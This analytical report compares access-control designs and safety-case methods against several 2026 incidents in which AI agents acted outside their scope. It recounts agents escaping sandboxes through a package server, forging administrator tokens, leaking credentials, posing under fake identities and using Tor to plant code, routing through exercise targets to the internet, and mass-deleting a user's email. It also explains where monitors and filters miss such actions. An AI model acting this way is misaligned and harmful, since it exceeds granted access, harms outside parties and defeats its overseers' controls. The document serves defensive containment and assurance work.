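*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates conducted for Cequence Security. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65 percent of the respondents' organizations, and 29 percent reported a measurable impact. TechInformed describes Cequence as a vendor of security for AI agents, so Cequence had a commercial interest in the result.

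The figure would be weak evidence even if the sponsor were neutral. It counts organizations that had any incident and doesn't measure how often incidents happened, so a firm with one minor incident in a million tasks counts the same as a firm with daily problems. Cequence says the respondents worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, and larger organizations have more chances for something to go wrong.

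The result may also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 8 percent of respondents said that agents never exceed their intended permissions. The 65 percent figure could be too low, because 47 percent of EMA's respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents, and some who reported no incidents may not have noticed them.

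## How the three kinds of access control fare against the recorded cases

The table below is inferred from what the agents did in the 2026 incidents, because nobody has rerun those incidents with a different access system. It lists what capabilities, phone-style permissions and the controls in agent frameworks would each have limited, what each would have missed, and the assumptions each relies on.

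Anthropic's exercises and AISI's tests have separate rows because only AISI had deliberately granted internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes.

| Case | Capabilities | Phone-style permissions | Agent-framework controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | Limit: writing files, and choosing addresses for the server to contact. Miss: messages carried by download requests. Assume: the server refuses callers without a capability. | Limit: new kinds of access, such as administrator rights. Miss: messages written with access an agent already has. Assume: someone can answer for thousands of agents. | Limit: direct connections, and actions a reviewer recognizes as out of scope. Miss: what the server does for an agent. Assume: testers count the server as a route to the internet. |
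| Anthropic's misconfigured exercises | Limit: which machines an agent can contact. Miss: traffic that a permitted machine passes on. Assume: the real network matches the list. | Limit: the first outside connection, which would have revealed the mistake. Miss: connections made through a target machine. Assume: someone is available for up to 34 hours. | Limit: commands that plainly attack outsiders. Miss: attacks that look like part of the exercise. Assume: the reviewer knows the scope. |
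| AISI's open internet access | Limit: the agent to downloading listed tools, with no way to post or open accounts. Miss: misuse of a listed tool. Assume: testers know which tools the agent will need. | Limit: very little, because testers wanted the agents online. Miss: what an agent does on an approved site. Assume: the tester can foresee how the agent will use the access. | Limit: connections to unlisted sites, and posts that a reviewer blocks. Miss: deception that looks like ordinary work on a project. Assume: someone has written down what is off limits. |
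| The OpenClaw inbox | Limit: the agent to reading. Miss: leaks of what it reads. Assume: the mail service offers read-only access. | Limit: each deletion or batch of deletions. Miss: deletions covered by an earlier approval. Assume: the user reads the question. | Limit: commands that match a rule. Miss: the same deletion worded differently. Assume: the rule is in the harness, not the prompt. |

### The inbox

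The inbox is the simplest case. Summer Yue had in effect asked for a permission prompt, but her request existed only in the model's context, where it was lost. Android checks permissions in a separate system process, so an app can't lose them this way. A rule in the harness would also have survived the loss of that context.

But that rule would have had to detect the deletion. The screenshot Willison describes shows the agent running shell commands, one with a comment about a "nuclear option" for old mail, so a rule that covered only a "delete email" tool would not have applied. With a read-only token, the mail service would have refused the deletions whatever commands the agent ran.

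Earlier approvals could also have weakened the protection a prompt gives. Goldman (2026) reports that the workflow had run in a test inbox for weeks. A user who had approved deletions there every day might have clicked "don't ask again", and that approval might then have covered the real inbox too. A capability for the test inbox would have given no access to the real one.

Capabilities would also have made the agent easier to stop. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had to get to the computer and kill all its processes to end the run. If the agent had used the mailbox through a revocable capability, she could have cut off its access from her phone.

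### A read-only capability for the package server

Suppose OpenAI had given each agent a capability to download packages from a fixed list, in place of the shared credential. The server would accept no other kind of request. Several steps in the incident would then have failed:

- No agent could have left the note of May 12, which was a file written to the server.
- Agents could not have used the server to reach websites, because a request would name a package on the list and could not contain an address. The server had been a confused deputy, using its own internet access to open addresses that agents supplied.
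- Agents could not have become administrators as they did on June 26. According to OpenAI, an agent used the shared credential to get a refresh token, which renews access, and submitted it together with a forged administrator token. The forgery had an invalid signature, but the server returned a valid administrator token anyway.

OpenAI tried a weaker version of this change when it removed the shared credential. Agents had been able to write files with that credential, although OpenAI's timeline describes it as a "reader". Agents were leaving messages again within three days of the rebuild.

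METR's account helps explain why. The server cached its users' requests and did not keep their activity separate. Some agents requested web pages with made-up names, and the names then appeared in the cache. This let them use read requests to write text that other agents could read.

A fixed list of packages matters more than the label "read-only" because it limits how much information an agent can send in a request. If an agent can request any name of 100 printable characters, each request can carry about 657 bits, enough for a full sentence. If it must choose from a list of 1,000 packages, its choice can carry at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, and none if other agents can't see the request.

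The capability would also have been useless if the server gave access to callers without one. On July 9, agents obtained one-year tokens without logging in. Agents can also exploit flaws in the download process. On July 13, they got the server to fetch a malicious Ruby package and used a flaw in how it processed such packages to run commands on it. A fixed list would have excluded that package, but a listed package might have triggered another flaw.

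A capability of this kind would probably have prevented the message board in May. Its effect on the July attack is less clear, since that depends on what flaws the agents could have found through a much narrower interface. The capability would also have blocked some legitimate work, because OpenAI's tasks had different needs and somebody would have had to write a list for each type.

After the incident, OpenAI went further and removed the package server from these environments. Its new rules bar high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, except for a cached service that some workflows need. In capability terms, the old design restricted the agents' permission to use the internet, and the new one is meant to restrict their authority too.

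### A prompt for internet access

If AISI's system had asked a tester at the start of each run whether the agent could use the internet, the tester would almost certainly have said yes, because AISI had already decided to give agents internet access so they could download tools.

Asking a tester to approve each website would have helped only a little. The agent that tried to plant malicious code did so on GitHub, which also hosts many of the tools a hacker might download. A tester who allowed GitHub for downloads would also have given the agent access to the site where it used fake identities to get its code approved. Asking for approval to use Tor might have worked better. The agent used this anonymity network to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and that traffic alerted AISI's security team.

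Prompts would have been most useful if they had described the action, such as creating an account or submitting code to a stranger's project. Downloading tools requires neither, so a careful tester would probably have refused. But the system would have had to distinguish these actions from ordinary web traffic, and someone would have had to answer at all hours, since the behavior lasted from a Saturday until the following Tuesday. If each of the 122 runs had produced ten prompts, testers would have had to answer 1,220, nearly all about harmless requests. Yan's participants approved much of the overreach after far fewer prompts.

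The same prompt could have helped at Anthropic, because its testers believed the exercises had no internet access and would have realized something was wrong if they had seen a request to go online. But the prompt would have had to come from the edge of the network. Anthropic's internal research model got online by routing its traffic through the exercise's target machines, so a check on the agent's own computer would have shown only connections to those targets.

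AISI has since decided to require a justification for internet access in each test, instead of granting it by default. That seems more useful than a yes-or-no prompt, because a tester who writes "to download tools" may notice that the agent doesn't need to post anything. The institute is also adding the finer network controls that it already used in all its other evaluations.

### OpenAI's tests of its safeguards

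Only OpenAI and Anthropic have tested safeguards against these incidents, and they did so afterward, on their own models. They tested prompts, harnesses, filters and automated reviewers. Nobody has tested capabilities or phone-style permissions on these cases.

OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task, and compared the simple system prompts it uses for research models with the harness and system prompt from its products. In preliminary experiments, the product setup could reduce the attacks to less than 1 percent of the baseline. OpenAI calls the harness Codex in one part of its report and ChatGPT in another.

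This is a large effect, but the harness and the prompt changed together, so the test doesn't show which mattered. The prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds. If the prompt caused most of the effect, it might fade during a long run, as the effect of scope reminders did with Mythos 5.

OpenAI also gives only the ratio, not the baseline. If one in ten agents given the simple prompt attacked outside infrastructure, 1 percent of that rate would be one in a thousand. According to METR, the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and at the lower rate 20,000 agents would still include about 20 attackers. One attacker could be enough to start an incident if the agents can communicate, since a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

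OpenAI then ran Auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions, on a set of runs from the incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless actions it would also have flagged, so the result doesn't show how well it distinguishes the two. In normal use, some of the relevant calls might never have reached the reviewer, because actions such as writing messages in folder names may not need elevated permissions.

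METR did not check any of these results, because its investigation did not cover how well safeguards work. But it thought OpenAI's filters against hacking, which were off during the tests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

### Anthropic's tests of its safeguards

Anthropic tested its cyber classifiers, which are filters against hacking, and Claude Code's auto mode on three of its four incidents, leaving out the one that involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

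| Incident | Would the filters have blocked it? | Actions auto mode would have denied | What the model did after a block, in a few replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Yes | 66% | Often tried similar actions, which auto mode also blocked |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real site |
| Internal research model | Yes | 7% | Rarely tried to continue |

Anthropic concludes that the filters would have blocked all three incidents and that auto mode would have caught two.

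The filters' perfect score is weak evidence that they can detect an agent going out of bounds. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would have ended the test before the model had done anything wrong. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each filter flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. The filters detect hacking whether or not anyone has authorized it. That is useful against a customer who wants help with an attack, but it makes the filters impractical for hacking tests, and Anthropic doesn't use them there.

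Auto mode is supposed to judge whether an action fits the user's request, so its results are more relevant. It did badly with the internal research model, possibly because the attack looked much like a normal exercise. Its reviewer was also instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity, so it had to decide which machines belonged to the exercise, which the agent had already got wrong.

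Even if auto mode had blocked few actions, it might eventually have alerted someone, because it asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it blocked a steady 7 percent of actions, it would reach 20 blocks after about 286 actions, and the attack lasted for more than 400. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that a model could have carried out any of these attacks without the user knowing. But a user who knows about an action may still approve it, as Anthropic's paid testers usually did with dangerous commands.

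The percentages in the table come from transcripts of runs in which auto mode was not active. In a real session, the model would have responded to each refusal, so the rest of the run would have been different. Anthropic continued some runs from the point of a block, but too few to estimate how often Mythos 5 would have found a way around the block. In those replays the model made only fairly simple changes to its approach. The original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, which would have left time for many more attempts.

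Both companies also report that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught some of this behavior.

None of these results shows that the safeguards would have been on. All three organizations deliberately ran their hacking tests without filters, and they will need to do so again. The safety of such tests depends more on the network around the agent. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as it intended.

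## Safety arguments for agents whose actions can change

A safety argument does not need a complete list of an agent's actions if its claim is more limited or it uses other evidence. The developer can restrict what the actions affect, limit the claim to a recorded configuration, reassess the claim when the model improves, or rely partly on the model to refrain from harmful actions.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

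If code in a container can't send anything out, it matters much less which packages the agent installs or what scripts it writes. An argument of this kind has two premises:

1. Whatever the agent runs, its code can contact only the services in a set *R*.
2. No request to a service in *R* can cause serious harm.

New commands and packages don't change *R*, so the reviewer has to keep a much shorter list complete. But the reviewer has to know everything each service might do for the agent, including which other services it can contact. At OpenAI, for example, *R* included a package server that could reach the internet.

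After the July attack, OpenAI blocked all outbound network access from its research containers, then removed that server. Its new design assumes that an agent may take over any single container, service or machine. Anthropic has asked for stricter limits from outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the only outside connection in a hacking test should be to the model's own API, and the keys for that API should stay outside the environment.

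These limits make some work impossible, such as downloading a tool that nobody installed beforehand, so OpenAI and Anthropic both allow exceptions. The limits are often impractical for an office assistant, because a mail service has to be in *R* and an email can carry any secret the assistant has read.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Barriers are software, so a capable agent may find unknown flaws in them. OpenAI adds that a barrier can weaken later, when several unrelated changes combine to open a gap. Removing a service still helps, because the agent can't exploit flaws in a server it can't contact. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to test the barriers regularly, although a barrier that withstands those attacks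 could still fail against a new one.

### When extra layers help

Anthropic found that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI now puts two layers of network isolation around high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster of machines it runs on. An extra layer helps more if the layers fail for different reasons.

Suppose there are three layers and each fails against 1 percent of attacks. If the failures are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause that defeats all three at once, such as a server that every layer trusts. The probability becomes

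$$0.001 + 0.009^3 \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly change this. Over 20,000 runs with one attack each, the developer should expect 0.02 breaches if the failures are independent and about 20 if they are not.

Something similar happened on July 9, when an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then got out by exploiting the package server, which those controls still let it contact. A third layer that also allowed traffic to that server would not have stopped it.

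Developers can measure whether layers share weaknesses by running the same 1,000 attacks against each one separately. If two layers each miss ten attacks and their failures are independent, they would share 0.1 misses on average, so even two or three shared misses would suggest a common cause. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, call for this kind of measurement for tools that check an agent's code. They warn that tools the agent helped write may all miss the same things.

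A safeguard that works differently from a firewall is less likely to have the same flaws. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitor could become less effective if models learned to hide their reasoning.

### Tying the claim to a configuration

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as a question for research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until the system is retired.

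Cârlan and colleagues proposed an answer that year called a dynamic safety case. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), it links claims to the state of the system and to live measurements, and a partly automated process helps people revise the case. *A Structured Approach* offers its own pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that the update followed a controlled process, that live measurements are within limits set in advance, and that safety tests found no statistically significant decline from the previous version.

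A test can easily show no significant decline in safety because it has too few runs. If a new tool leads to a harmful action in an average of one in 500 runs, a test of 100 runs has about an 82 percent chance of containing none.

Barrett and colleagues show how a safety case can include a claim that specified changes void. They wrote one for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write product code. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. If the model version, the software around the model, or the set of permissions changes, the agent can propose code but can't merge it into the product until the new configuration passes the tests. The case is a worked example and most of its evidence is still marked "to be gathered", so it doesn't show that the rule would keep the risk that low.

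Most agents would need a more detailed record than this, including:

- the model, the harness and the system prompt, with their versions
- each tool's description and input schema, and the version of the server behind it
- the installed packages
- the credentials and the access each one gives
- the addresses the agent's code can contact, and what the services there can contact in turn

Under such a rule, connecting a payment service to the hotel's booking agent would have suspended the agent's approval until someone had looked at refunds. But not every change needs a full review. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation for changes that affect a robot's physical authority or exposure to hazards.

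Maintaining the record could be too much work. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence and changes that people manage, and that AI systems strain all three. A coding agent that installs three packages an hour would void its safety case with each installation. The developer could instead approve a range of configurations, such as any combination of packages from a reviewed list, but the safety claim would then have to hold for the least safe combination.

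Some changes also don't appear in the record, such as new code behind a tool whose description and version number stay the same. The record works best for things the developer controls. For everything else, the safety argument has to rely on limits on what the agent can reach.

### Official guidance on reassessment

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes close to requiring reassessment when an agent gains tools. Companies that sign it commit to light evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They may define these points by time, computing power, user access or "affordances", a term that usually covers the tools a model can use. Because affordances are only one example, a company could choose other triggers. The Code also calls for a fuller risk assessment before a model's release. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown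 University, it calls for one before a significant update as well.

The Code covers providers of the most powerful models, not other firms that build systems with them. Providers should consider the software they can reasonably foresee their models becoming part of. But a hotel that gives its booking agent a payment tool has no duty under the Code to reassess the agent.

Other industries have firmer rules. Barrett and colleagues note that ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, and UL 4600, one for autonomous products, require a similar reassessment when someone modifies a system. For AI agents, Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators are stricter than the Code on this point because they call for checking the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation, but they apply only to hacking tests of models with reduced safeguards.

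### Reassessing when only the model changes

A configuration that is safe for one model may be unsafe for its successor, as AISI found with open internet access. AISI's testers now have to justify that access, so a more capable model should no longer get it by default.

A time limit alone is not enough to keep a safety argument valid when an agent's abilities can change. Google DeepMind published an inability case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The case was supposed to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), outside reviewers object that this limit was not tied to anything measurable. During those months, the developer would also be working to add some of the abilities the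 model was supposed to lack. Planning, understanding its situation and working out what people believe make an assistant more useful, but they also help with deception. The reviewers want such a case to state what observed behavior would invalidate it.

They also sketched a likely deployment as a system of 11 components. DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model. Memory, retrieved documents and tool results could give a deployed agent an awareness of its situation that the model lacked in the tests, so the agent's abilities can grow even if the model stays the same.

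A single round of thorough reassessment took six reviewers three months, with each working about a day a week. A developer that releases models every few weeks would have to rely on faster, shallower checks for most of them.

Developers reassess a model by testing its abilities, and the worst incidents of 2026 happened during such tests. They have to make their first judgment about a new model's test environment before anyone knows what the model can do, so the environment should be able to contain a more capable model than they expect. Anthropic tells evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. This should happen under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length, because some evaluations involve thousands of runs and a flaw that the model misses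 in ten attempts may turn up in ten thousand.

### Counting on the model's restraint

Access rules can't distinguish some unauthorized actions from authorized ones, such as sending a booking agent the guest list along with the performance dates. To cover these actions, the safety argument needs the premise that the model will usually stay within what the user authorized. Agents overstepped in about a fifth of runs in AuthorizationBench, which suggests that this premise isn't yet safe to rely on where a single mistake would be serious.

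To support the premise, a developer would need tests that resemble the agent's actual use. The tests should use the same harness and system prompt as the deployed agent, because OpenAI's models attacked outside systems far less often when they ran with the harness and system prompt from its products. Changing either would therefore invalidate this evidence too. The tests should also include long runs and impossible tasks, and the model should not be able to tell that it is being tested, which is increasingly hard to arrange.

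If an agent never oversteps in *n* independent runs, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate of overstepping is below about 3/*n*. Showing with the same confidence that an agent oversteps in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Training records could add to this evidence by showing how well a developer had removed flaws that let a model cheat. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with such flaws. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while none of the public models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. This shows that flawed environments can make a model reckless, but it does not establish that training on good ones is enough to make a model reliable. When Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month in the spring, it found problems in more than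 10 percent of them, and it admits that some flawed ones still got through.

Clear instructions give the model a boundary to respect. Anthropic tells evaluators to state what is in scope in every prompt and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no internet access when it does, it may explain away evidence that the access is real, as Mythos 5 did.

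AISI argues that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." That seems right for hacking tests, where other barriers are available and one failure can harm strangers. Barrett and colleagues also avoid relying on the model's restraint, since they assume it has bad intentions. The safety of an assistant that handles someone's email has to depend partly on the model's restraint, but the developer can limit the possible damage, for example by letting the assistant draft messages but not send them.

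### An inability argument in repaired form

The table condenses one branch of the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues, with each part adapted to a coding agent that users can reach only through the developer's service.

| Part | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't help a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. | The same is true of this model version in the recorded configuration, for three months or until a listed change. |
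| Routes to harm | The developer has identified the easiest ways to cause serious harm. | The developer has also worked out what each connected service could do for the agent. |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails the hacking tasks could not give this help. | The same is true when the model can use every tool in the configuration and install any package it allows. |
| Testing effort | Testers brought out the model's full ability. | Testers used tools at least as strong as any that users can connect, and ran trials in which people carried out the model's advice by hand. |
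| Result | The model scored below the apprentice's level. | It scored below that level by a margin fixed in advance. |
| Reach | None | The agent's code can contact only the listed services, and recent attempts to break this limit failed. |
| Revision | If monitoring finds a new kind of attack, the developer revises the case. | The same applies, and a new model, tool, credential or network path also suspends the claim. The agent loses the affected access until it passes the tests again. |

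The premise about testing effort is now easier to support because it no longer has to cover any tool that anyone might build, only the tools the service permits and what a person could do by hand. The limit on reach doesn't stop a user from copying an attack out of the conversation and running it elsewhere, so the hacking tests still have to show that the model can't write such an attack.

Goemans and colleagues worry that commercial pressure will discourage developers from shutting down a model when its safety case fails. Under the new revision rule, the agent loses access automatically and stays without it until the developer does the work to restore it.

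The premise about reach makes the argument partly a control argument, since it relies on restrictions as well as on the model's weakness. If the developer published the weights, anyone could run the model with other tools and no limit on its reach, and the repaired argument would no longer apply. The argument has no premise about restraint, because an inability argument is supposed to hold even if the model is willing to help an attacker.
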